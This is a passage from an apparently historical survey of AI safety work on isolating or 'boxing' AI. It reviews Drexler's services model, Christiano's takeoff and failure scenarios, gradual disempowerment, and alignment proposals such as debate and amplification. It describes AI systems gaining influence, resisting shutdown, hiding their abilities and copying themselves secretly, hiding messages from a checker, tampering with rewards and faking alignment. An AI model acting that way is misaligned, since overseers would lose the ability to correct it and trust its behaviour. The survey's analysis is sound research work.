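Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because systems built from separate parts tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he doubted that the services would stay ahead. In computer vision and language processing, he wrote, training a system on the whole problem had worked better than a structured approach, and robotics seemed to be going the same way. He therefore expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could make one. If so, the services would fail Christiano's competitiveness requirement.

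Drexler had argued in the report that end-to-end training was compatible with his model, since developers could use it to make individual services. In emails that Shah published with permission, Drexler added that people found a single agent more efficient because of "an illusion of simplicity". An agent that can do everything must contain all the skills and coordination that the services provide, and putting them in an opaque box only hides them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a general agent would be simpler to design, but a weaker one to Shah, whose point was that training often finds a better arrangement than engineers do.

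After these emails, Shah divided the disagreement into two parts. He still expected opaque, well-integrated systems to gradually replace modular ones. But he thought it reasonable to predict that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans, so he and Drexler may have nearly agreed on this second point. He remained worried about "inner optimizers", meaning parts of a trained system that pursue their own goals.

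A commenter called jvmncs suggested that the two designs could be combined. Several services, such as a keyboard's auto-correction and a machine translator, could share one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed, but he expected the shared model to become harder to interpret. The proposed shared model resembles the general language models of the following years more closely than most of the examples in Drexler's report do.

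The outcome of the dispute matters for isolation because Drexler's restrictions work at the boundaries between components. If one network does everything, it has no such boundaries inside it, and developers can control only what enters and leaves the whole system. They must then again decide how much contact with the world that system should have, which is the question his model was supposed to replace.

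Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* on his blog in January 2019. He considered the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. He worried, among other things, that Drexler had replaced a fuzzy concept of AGI with a fuzzy concept of a service. The concept of a service made sense for existing software but might not for far more powerful technology. Wei Dai agreed, noting that "service" covered everything from image classifiers to strategic planners, and that the planners were hard to tell apart from AGI. Drexler had admitted in the report that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Ngo still thought it was worth looking for ways to make modular, bounded systems more competitive.

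### Time to prepare

Drexler had argued that people would have superintelligent services before anyone built a superintelligent agent, and could use them to prepare defences strong enough to contain such an agent later. Wei Dai's main objection was that he did not see why there would be time for this preparation. In the comments on Shah's summary, he asked why somebody could not simply connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect the result to the internet.

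Shah answered that Drexler would not call this an agent in the dangerous sense, because nobody had trained the combined system towards one long-term goal, and people could still inspect the plans before anything acted on them. He suggested that long-term planning might also be unusually hard, since existing techniques produced systems that optimised over limited periods. But he accepted that the timing was a crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

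Dai's objection seems the stronger of the two on this point. Inspection helps only if the person connecting the services wants to inspect the plans, and someone in a hurry to build an agent, as Dai imagined, may not.

He also worried that the services most useful for safety would appear late, because they would depend on many simpler ones, and that access to the simpler ones would be hard to limit in the meantime. Section 33 therefore counts against Drexler's optimism, because capability that is too widespread to isolate is probably also too widespread to restrict while the defences are unfinished.

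Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Shah's summary, read the report as implying that senior decision-makers would have powerful planning services and would probably restrict everyone else's access to them. He noted that this depended on fairly responsible organisations developing the services well before others could build anything equally powerful. He found this assumption plausible, but thought it one of the weakest parts of the analysis. In his own review, *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he described military AI as especially risky because military goals are hard to specify and the incentive to get ahead of competitors is strong.

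### Drexler's second look, and the fit with today's models

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. Drexler revisited the report in 2023 in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*. He thought his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. He also emphasised that he had meant to add to the older concern about agents, not to dismiss it.

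The largest surprise was that a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, whereas Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. Developers could adapt the model to a narrow job with further training or written instructions. He concluded that general capabilities make focused services easier to produce. He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He now thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and that people would likely develop them even though services had made them less valuable.

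He was still worried about safety. A language model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a power-seeking machine, whatever task its developers intended. He wrote that the risks in his report had become more concrete and urgent, and he expected misaligned humans, whether irresponsible, power-hungry or malicious, to be the dominant threat. He did not reassess section 33, on boxes, because he left sections 26 to 37 out of the review, considering them outside its focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise.

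AI has spread through the economy much as that section predicted. Millions of people use strong models, and many organisations build on them, so no single box could hold most of the world's AI. Ownership is more concentrated than use, because a fairly small number of companies train the most capable systems. That is nearer to the centralised possibility that Drexler allowed for in section 34. Such a company can still test a new model in isolation before giving anyone outside access.

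Drexler's local restrictions have held up unevenly. He wrote in 2019 that abilities far from a system's task, such as a translator's ability to guide a vehicle, would be "reliably absent". That is no longer a safe assumption when the translator is a general language model that can also write software. Developers can still limit the data, memory and outside programs a model has for a particular job, and these restrictions work much as he described. Current agents, in which a model makes a plan and carries it out through other programs, often on the internet, look much like the combination Wei Dai proposed in 2019.

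## Forecasts and failure scenarios set in an economy full of AI

Anyone who describes a future with AI in detail has to decide who owns the AI, what it is connected to and who depends on it. An argument can leave these details out, so a scenario can reveal assumptions that an argument does not. Christiano wrote two widely discussed scenarios, a 2018 forecast of how AI would change the economy and a 2019 account of how that change could go wrong. In both, people use AI for most kinds of work before it is powerful enough to overwhelm them.

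### Slow takeoff as a rate of growth

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted a slow takeoff, in which world economic output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, any growing economy would pass this test, because a year in which output doubles is always part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also quotes him as expecting an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

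Output that doubles in n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, which is 9% for an eight-year doubling, 19% for four years, 41% for two and 100% for one. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even the four-year doubling of a "slow" takeoff means growth about six times faster than usual. Christiano expected a gap of years, not months or decades, between AI that could raise growth to about 50% a year and AI that could raise it to 100%.

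The economy could not grow like this if AI stayed in the laboratory. Suppose that output produced without AI keeps growing by 3% a year. After four years, it would be 1.03^4, or about 1.13, times the starting output. For total output to double, AI would have to supply the remaining 0.87, about 44% of everything then produced. It would have to do much of the work in most large industries before the first year in which output doubled. A sealed oracle could design new products, but people would still have to make and sell them, and human labor would soon be the bottleneck.

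Christiano told Filan in 2021 that the world might be heading for a state in which machines did virtually all the important cognitive work. He thought AI would also run most of the militaries that mattered unless people were really careful.

He expected this mainly because somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one, and the slightly worse AI will already be very valuable. If a project can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the economy. That developer would have had six months of enormous profits. The argument depends on developers selling what they build, because a company that kept its AI to itself would forgo the profits that make the earlier project worthwhile.

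Christiano expected AI systems to become more useful fairly steadily, because their developers try to make them useful. Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, because people have brains much like those of chimpanzees but can do vastly more with them. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology.

### Automated companies, police and advisers

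In March 2019, Christiano described how such a world might fail in *What failure looks like*. His story has two parts, both of which assume that researchers have failed to solve alignment. He thought failure would probably look different from the stereotyped catastrophe, which he described as a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise and quickly gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else.

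The first part is about measurement. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because the result is hard to score. Machine learning makes people far better at reaching goals they can measure over short periods, so it widens existing gaps, such as the one between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

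Christiano then described how several institutions would change as this gap grows. Companies deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, until most of their profit comes from manipulation, captured regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies try to use their money to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have done so. Police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding their failures and coercing citizens. Legislators face similar pressure to appear to solve problems.

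For a while people notice the trouble and correct the measures. Later the system becomes too complex for people to reason about, and the corrections depend on trial and error by machines. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer. Some states may "put on the brakes", but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. This is Christiano's 2016 argument about restricted AI, applied to countries.

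The AI systems in this part stay where their owners put them and do what their owners trained them to do, so nothing resembles an escape. The advisers show this most clearly. They do harm by giving advice, which is all an oracle does, so limiting them to a narrow text channel would not protect the investors. Isolating one system would also achieve little, because the harm comes from the combined effect of millions of them.

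In the second part, some of the systems seek influence for its own sake. Training searches through a huge number of possible ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well once it understands its situation, because performing well gets it more influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. Selecting systems that seem honest would only teach them to seem honest.

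At first these systems gain influence by being useful. They provide services, make sensible policy recommendations and try to make people happy. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company steals money, or a law enforcement system starts to seize resources and defend itself when officials try to shut it down. If people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into a larger response.

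Eventually so much depends on automation that people could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, each pushing other systems into conditions they were not trained for. Christiano also described a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order, find that it is ignored, and run into the same problem when they try to respond.

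He thought unaided humans could hardly withstand such a cascade without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on machines, which might be very expensive. That is the closest he comes to recommending isolation. By then, isolation would mean withdrawing AI from institutions that already depend on it, which is much harder than isolating a new system.

Christiano's whole story assumes "reasonably broad deployment of AI", and he wrote that this becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer to the stereotype he had started from, with much the same basic problems occurring inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. His expectation of wide deployment therefore depended on his forecast of takeoff speed, which he knew might be wrong.

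Christiano's post reached a large part of the field. Many later posts link to it, including two annual reviews of alignment research, a curriculum for newcomers to AI safety and a survey that asked researchers about scenarios of this kind. One reviewer wrote that students of Yudkowsky had long thought about a single AI improving itself to superintelligence in "a world much like our own". They valued the post for showing how the same risks might play out after AI had changed society. Christiano had said that none of his concerns were new, but this praise suggests that some of his readers were more used to imagining them in a world that AI had not yet changed.

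### Harm that needs many users

Two works on AI policy from the same period also assume that AI will be widely used. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and elsewhere, and the report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017.

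Brundage and colleagues' central claim is that AI would let more people carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. An attack that takes skilled human labour is expensive, so few people can carry it out, and they have to choose their targets. Criminals who write convincing fraudulent emails to particular victims, for example, must research each one unless AI does that work. The researchers also expected attacks that had been impractical, such as those by swarms of thousands of tiny drones. People who use AI for defence would create new weaknesses, because attackers can deceive a learning system or corrupt the data it learns from.

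*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested exploring ways to control who gets a system. These included assessing some research for risk before publication and "central access licensing", in which customers use a system through its provider and never receive a copy. Such licensing is a form of control, but it is almost the opposite of boxing, since it manages a large number of users and assumes that they should have the service.

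The report is still weak evidence about isolation, because Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and nobody had proposed sealing off AI of that kind. But they also expected AI to play a central role in many security problems well before it could outperform humans at everything, just as it already had commercial uses without being able to do whole jobs. Like Christiano, they thought weaker systems would be in use before the strongest ones arrived.

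They left out harm that arises without malice, such as when companies race each other and neglect safety. A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) addressed this kind of harm. Policy discussions usually divided AI risk into misuse and accidents, and both categories focus on the last person or machine in a chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third category, structural risk, in which technology changes the situation everyone is in.

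Their historical example is the railway system of 1914. Some historians think that its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped start a war that few of them wanted. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might create a similar danger by helping a country find its rival's hidden missiles. The rival, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, would be tempted to strike first in a crisis, possibly without using any AI.

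Zwetsloot and Dafoe also showed how competition can lead a company to disable a safeguard. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that sudden stops would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The owners of an AI system confined to a "box" could likewise remove its restrictions.

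They argued that in many cases the risk would hardly change if one actor behaved better. Like Drexler's argument about widespread capability, this counts against relying on isolation in a single laboratory. But their examples are cars, missiles and cyberattacks, and they did not discuss how to handle an AI that might itself try to gain power.

### The objection that AI would have no time to spread

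Yudkowsky rejected the premise that the economy would change first. He had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about the speed of the AI revolution as early as 2008, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes that debate as the prelude to his later one with Christiano. In his detailed 2021 reply to Christiano's forecast, he expected the world economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

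The first of his two main reasons was that a small technical improvement can have an enormous effect. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and grows without limit if it produces 1.001. He thought AI that improves itself might behave similarly. An AI's incentives can change just as abruptly, since it has reason to behave well when it can hide 95% of what it is doing but reason to act once it can hide everything.

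The second reason was that new technology spreads slowly. Laws and bureaucracies limit growth in housing, medicine and trade, and better software doesn't remove those limits. A perfect translation program would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. Yudkowsky thought somebody might make a lot of money selling superhuman translation for six months, but a research prototype far ahead of anything on the market would then end the world anyway.

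Christiano disagreed with this partly over numbers. He told Filan that when AI systems become as good as people at AI research, progress should be only modestly faster than before, because they amount to one more team of researchers. If AI productivity had been doubling every year, the next doubling would still take six months to a year. By then the leading project might cost $500 billion, and the whole world might be watching it. He guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, and he thought Yudkowsky might say one month.

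Output growth is an imperfect test of which of them is right about deployment. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that the part of the economy driven by AI can grow for years before it is large enough to affect the total. In an invented example, the AI part triples every year while the rest grows by 3% a year. A four-year doubling then finishes about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow, but only just. If the AI part quadruples every year instead, the four-year doubling does not finish in time and takeoff counts as fast, even though AI already supplies about a third of the world's output when the one-year doubling begins.

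A takeoff can therefore be fast by Christiano's definition and still follow wide deployment. Yudkowsky's version differs because the decisive system is never released commercially. AI can also be widely deployed without rapid economic growth, as it was by 2026, when the world economy was growing far more slowly than 19% a year.

Yudkowsky, the best-known believer in a fast takeoff, did not picture developers isolating their AI either. In one sketch, which he offered only as a possibility, a company uses an AI to help build its successors. The AI realises that it must hide its abilities from people, builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals computing power.

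The dispute also limits how far these scenarios can be taken to represent the field's views. Christiano announced his forecast on the AI Alignment Forum in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, where he wrote that "lots of people in the AI safety community have strongly opposing views". On the day the forecast appeared, Grace (2018) complained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that years of debate had changed few minds. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, but called the question open because many thinkers disagreed. Some readers said that Christiano's post had moved them towards his view, and at least one moved the other way. Christiano later put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%.

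A scenario shows what its author found plausible, but it is weak evidence of what the author expected, and a failure scenario is weaker still. Christiano warned that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. A failure story also has to include the conditions for failure, so he could not have set his in a world where everyone had successfully isolated AI. His forecast of takeoff is better evidence of what he expected, because he presented it as the likely course of events. Neither piece shows whether other researchers' safety plans relied on isolating AI.

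### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended Christiano's first part. They argued that humanity could permanently lose control without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without AI systems coordinating to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, states and cultures depend on people. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has to keep them reasonably healthy and content. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of people's influence comes from the dependence itself. If AI replaces human labour, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason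 to represent its citizens.

The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer decide much. The worse outcome is that AI outbids them for land and energy until they cannot afford basic necessities, even though the economy is booming.

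Competition drives the process from the start, as it did in Christiano's scenarios, because firms that insist on strict human oversight lose to firms that hand decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2019 piece by Christiano for the related point that AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to supervise. Christiano presented his problems as the most important ones if researchers fail at alignment, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that building AI systems that do what their designers intend would not be a sufficient remedy.

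In this scenario, no single decision to release an AI determines the outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which AI capability leads to widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people being unable to pay for what they need to survive. The measures it considers come mostly after deployment, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

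Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless presented their scenario as an alternative in 2025, six years after Christiano's post. They wrote that discussion of AI risk still largely concerned deliberate misuse and misaligned systems that act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, likewise treats rapid takeover as the conventional account and cites Yudkowsky and Bostrom for it.

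## What the alignment experiments and proposals assumed about contact with the world

Technical proposals show more clearly than failure stories whether alignment work relied on isolating AI systems, because they have to explain why a method would be safe. This section compares seven of the best-known papers from 2016–2019 by asking what the system does, who supervises it, whether the method still makes sense if the system acts outside the laboratory, and whether training cuts the system off from the world.

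### Robots, email and a web browser

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, studied accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine-learning systems. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. If it is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, it might close its eyes. If it learned its job in factories, it might use chemicals too harsh for an office, or try to wash a pet with soap.

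Amodei and colleagues accepted that a system that only gives people recommendations can usually do little harm. But they saw a general trend towards autonomy and thought that a machine directly controlling an industrial process, for example, could cause harm that people could not correct. This is close to Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, but they wrote mostly about agents.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the MIRI agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the same year, also uses examples with effects in the world. One system plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease, another has to make sure that somebody gets lunch, and another builds a house for a homeless family. Taylor and colleagues expected people to trust such systems with larger decisions and more autonomy as they improved.

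The clearest case came from DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018). Leike, Krueger and colleagues wanted machine learning to help with real tasks, from ordering food and answering email to software engineering and running a business. They noted that some agents are harder to align because they can do more, and compared a single robot arm with an agent that uses the internet through a web browser. They mentioned the browsing agent in passing, as an ordinary kind of system that a safety method might have to handle, well before developers gave language models browsers.

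### Limits inside the agent

A box limits an AI's effects by limiting its access. Research on side effects tries to limit them while the AI moves about freely. Amodei and colleagues began with the simplest idea, which is to penalise an agent for any difference between the present state of the world and the state it started from. This fails because the agent would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. It is better to compare the future the agent brings about with the future in which it does nothing. Taylor and colleagues described a version of this by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. In symbols,

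impact = D(P(V | π), P(V | ∅))

where V is a short summary of the state of the world, π is the agent's plan, ∅ is a plan of doing nothing, and D measures how far apart the two forecasts of V are.

The measure can't tell intended effects from unintended ones. An agent that builds a house changes the homeowner's life for years, so it could lower its measured impact by building the house and then keeping the owner out. Doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance if a robot is carrying a heavy box. Nobody had solved these problems, but the work makes little sense for a sealed AI, which has no objects around it to damage.

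Amodei and colleagues suggested some measures that resemble Bostrom's capability control. Developers could blind an agent to parts of its environment, or plant "trip wires", weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone and that would stop an agent that exploited them. They could also use a sandbox, a standard computer security tool, for which Amodei and colleagues cited a 2016 paper on containing AGI. The sandbox would separate the agent from its reward signal rather than from the world, so a robot could roam the whole office but not edit its own score.

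Leike and colleagues also worried that an agent could in theory give itself a higher score, because a player of *Super Mario World* can run arbitrary code from inside the game. They thought developers might have to strengthen the software and hardware that compute the reward. Methods that train an agent with rewards therefore need a barrier between the agent and the training system. This requirement is much weaker than isolation, because an agent can browse the web without having access to the computer that scores it.

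In the DeepMind paper, Leike and colleagues listed "containment breach" among the problems that arise when an agent has the wrong goals, because such an agent might try to get around any measures that limit its scope. They hoped that an agent with the right reward function would not want to do so. Their scheme relied on the agent's goals for safety, and the agent was supposed to respect any containment. They neither recommended containment nor advised against it.

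Taylor and colleagues used an example to show that supervising an AI is hard. It also shows that limiting an AI to one harmless kind of output may not stop it from communicating with an accomplice. In the example, system A draws pictures of cats, and system B checks them for hidden messages to an outsider. If A encrypts its message so that only the outsider can read it, the message looks like the random noise that every picture contains, and B cannot detect it even if B is more intelligent than A.

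### Training in simulators and in the open

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try things that may go badly. A mistake in a video game loses some points, but a mistake by a robot helicopter can cause a crash. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the more an agent explores in simulation, the less opportunity there is for catastrophe. Chalmers wanted to keep early AI in a simulated world for a similar reason. But Amodei and colleagues thought some exploration in the real world would probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation.

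Most of their suggestions were therefore ways to explore safely in the real world. A drone can experiment freely when it is high above the ground, since there is time to rescue it. An agent can ask a person before doing something risky, although it may act too often or too fast for anyone to keep up.

Leike and colleagues drew the same contrast. In a simulator, no action is unacceptable, because researchers can restart the program. An assistant that learns on real email might send a message it should never send, so it has to learn about such mistakes without making them. They listed this among the challenges their approach had to overcome.

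Both groups expected developers to train some systems in contact with the world, which is fairly direct evidence that they did not assume training would be isolated. The evidence is weaker for the most dangerous systems. Leike and colleagues wanted methods that would still work for superhuman agents, but their example here is a personal assistant, and they did not say that a laboratory should train a superhuman agent on live email.

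The experiments themselves mostly took place in simulators, and the reason was convenience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on tasks for which the agents never saw a score. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned to earn as much predicted reward as it could. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, then

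P(the person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

so a clip whose total is higher by one point should win about 73% of the time.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. The seven Atari games took 5,500 answers, and the results were more mixed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

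Contractors outside the research team gave most of the answers. Training the Atari agents for a day on a rented cloud computer cost about $25, while 5,000 human answers cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. A program learning *Pong* needed no safeguards, but the researchers presented the work as a step towards "complex real-world tasks".

The human supervision carried very little information. A contractor could choose the first clip, the second, neither, or "can't tell", which is at most two bits. The 5,500 answers total at most 11,000 bits, or about 1.4 kilobytes, less than a page of text. The researchers kept the channel this small because human time is expensive, though a designer of AI boxes would also want a narrow channel.

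They also found that supervision could not stop early. When the reward predictor learned only from answers given at the start of training, some *Pong* agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played very long rallies. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a reward function in advance, away from the environment, so that the agent could not influence it, but had warned that the function could then learn nothing more. The *Pong* agents show how this can go wrong. People have to keep giving feedback while an agent learns, but they can do so without connecting it to the internet.

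### Systems that answer questions

Comparing clips works only if people can tell which one is better. For tasks where they can't, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which trained agents help people judge new agents. If someone wants an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, simpler agents could summarise the plot and check the grammar so that the person does not have to read every draft. It was not yet known whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one round to the next.

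Two OpenAI papers from the same year addressed the problem by using systems that answer questions, as an oracle does. One of them, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), uses iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into easier ones, copies of the AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes its copies better helpers for the next round.

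In one of their five test problems, a shuffle moves each of 64 items to a new position, and someone asks where an item will be after 40 shuffles. The supervisor asks where it will be after 20, and then where an item in that position will be after 20 more. The supervisor only has to know how to halve the problem. In the experiments, a simple program took the person's place, and the AI consulted it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. An AI trained in the ordinary way, on correct answers, learned slightly faster but needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues said that these results were no evidence about whether people could break up real problems this way.

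The real problems that motivated "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) were economic policy, the security of large computer networks and the design of transit systems. The paper's appendix sketches how a person might compare two transit plans by asking about current passenger numbers, the cost of similar projects and interest rates. An AI isolated from the world could answer these questions only if somebody kept supplying it with data. Such a system only answers questions, but defending a network under attack would require turning its answers into actions very quickly.

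In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most useful true things. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that there is an express passport service. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and the researchers said only experiments could settle whether it is.

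A debate can settle questions far too large for the judge to work through. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a simulation with a million steps. One states what the simulation looks like halfway through, and the other says which half contains the error. Each round halves the disputed part, so after 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check. In complexity theory terms, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both sides played perfectly. Without a debate, the same judge could handle only NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to verify.

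Irving and colleagues tested a much simpler game, in which the debaters revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier that acted as the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Irving and colleagues intended debate for more than oracles, although it looks like a design for one. A question could include the whole internet, with the debaters showing the judge parts of web pages. To control a robot, the systems would hold one debate about each action during training, and afterwards the robot could act without debates. Irving and colleagues also wanted debaters to be about as strong as AI trained with no safety measures, which is Christiano's competitiveness requirement.

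The judge is in a similar position to the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, since a person has to read arguments from a system that may be very persuasive. A box would not help, because the danger comes from the arguments the judge has to read. Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing tricks. Irving and colleagues also let debaters reveal only small parts of a long answer, so that one could warn the judge about a harmful answer before the judge had seen most of it. This limits contact, but the warning works only if lies are easier to refute than to tell.

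Both designs remained influential. Many of the approaches listed in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) used iterated amplification. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed a weakness in the original debate scheme, which could require the honest debater to do an impossibly large amount of computation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

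### When training ends

Irving and colleagues called alignment "a training-time problem", because it is hard to fix the behaviour and incentives of an agent that has already been trained. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a way for training to fail without anyone noticing. Training selects a model according to a base objective, such as a high score, but the model may become an optimizer with a different goal, which the paper calls its mesa-objective. In "deceptive alignment", the model understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to its mesa-objective.

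Such a model has a reason to behave well as long as doing so protects its goal, for example while its developers can still retrain it. That reason may disappear when they finish training the model and deploy it in the world, so deployment is the dangerous moment.

The possibility of deceptive alignment counts against Chalmers's plan to watch an AI in a sealed environment until people trust it. If the model can tell a test from real use, a longer test mostly gives it more time to earn trust. A researcher with this worry might still want to limit a system's contact with the world after training as a precaution, because its good record would no longer be reliable evidence of how it will behave.

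### The answers side by side

| Work | What does the system do? | Who supervises it? | Does the method make sense outside the laboratory? | Does training cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Cleans an office: "clean up messes" | People, with a "limited oversight budget" | Yes: "direct control over the world" | Only partly: "some real-world exploration" |
| Taylor and colleagues | Various tasks, such as "build a house" | "human operators" | Yes: "operating in the real world" | Unspecified, but allows "online testing and modification" |
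| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Plays "Atari games" and moves simulated robots | Mostly "contractors" | That is the aim: "complex real-world tasks" | Yes, by the choice of task: "physics simulator" |
| Christiano and colleagues (2018) | Answers questions: "question-answering" | A person in theory, "a hard-coded algorithm" in the tests | Hoped for but untested: "complex real-world tasks" | Yes, by the choice of task: "toy algorithmic tasks" |
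| Irving and colleagues | Argues for an answer: "competing to convince" | "a human judge", or a model of one | Yes: "one debate per action" | Yes in the test, by the choice of task: "MNIST experiment" |
| Leike and colleagues | Office and business tasks: "answering emails" | The user, with agents that "assist the user" | Yes: "through a web browser" | Not always: "training […] on any real-world task" |
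| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Pursues a learned goal: "itself an optimizer" | The training process, through a "base objective" | Offers an analysis of "advanced machine learning systems", not a method | Unspecified; the model may obey only "as an instrumental goal" |

In all six papers that propose methods or research topics, safety depends on what the system learns to do and how well people can judge it. None of their central ideas requires the AI to be isolated while in use, which is good evidence that leading technical research did not rely on such isolation. The papers are weaker evidence about training, because the sealed experiments show only that games and puzzles are convenient, and only two papers comment explicitly on learning in the real world.

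The seven papers are also not independent of one another. Christiano and Amodei worked together on four of them. Taylor and colleagues thanked Christiano for many of the initial ideas in theirs, and Leike and colleagues described their method as a form of iterated amplification. The table may partly reflect how far Christiano's picture of AI had spread.

Whether the researchers thought developers should isolate powerful AI is harder to tell, because most of the papers don't mention the question. A paper about learning from video clips has no reason to discuss network security, whatever its writers think of it. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of researchers who reject isolation would leave it out of such a paper, and so would 80% of those who favour it. One paper that omits it would then raise the probability that its writers reject isolation from 50% to 53%. Three independent papers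 that omit it would raise the figure to about 59%, and seven to about 70%.

Amodei and colleagues cited research on containment and suggested borrowing a technique from it. Leike and colleagues also cited containment research. Other researchers were publishing papers on containment and oracles in the same years, so someone working on rewards could reasonably have left containment to them.

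## Research that still assumed an isolated AI, 2016–2019

The paper on containing AGI that Amodei and colleagues cited in 2016 came from a small group of researchers who still assumed the AI would be isolated. They worked mostly at universities and research institutes, and they disagreed about the purpose of isolation. Some wanted to isolate the AI for testing, others wanted to keep it isolated permanently as an oracle, and one team developed a mathematical proof that relied on a sealed room.

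### Containment for testing

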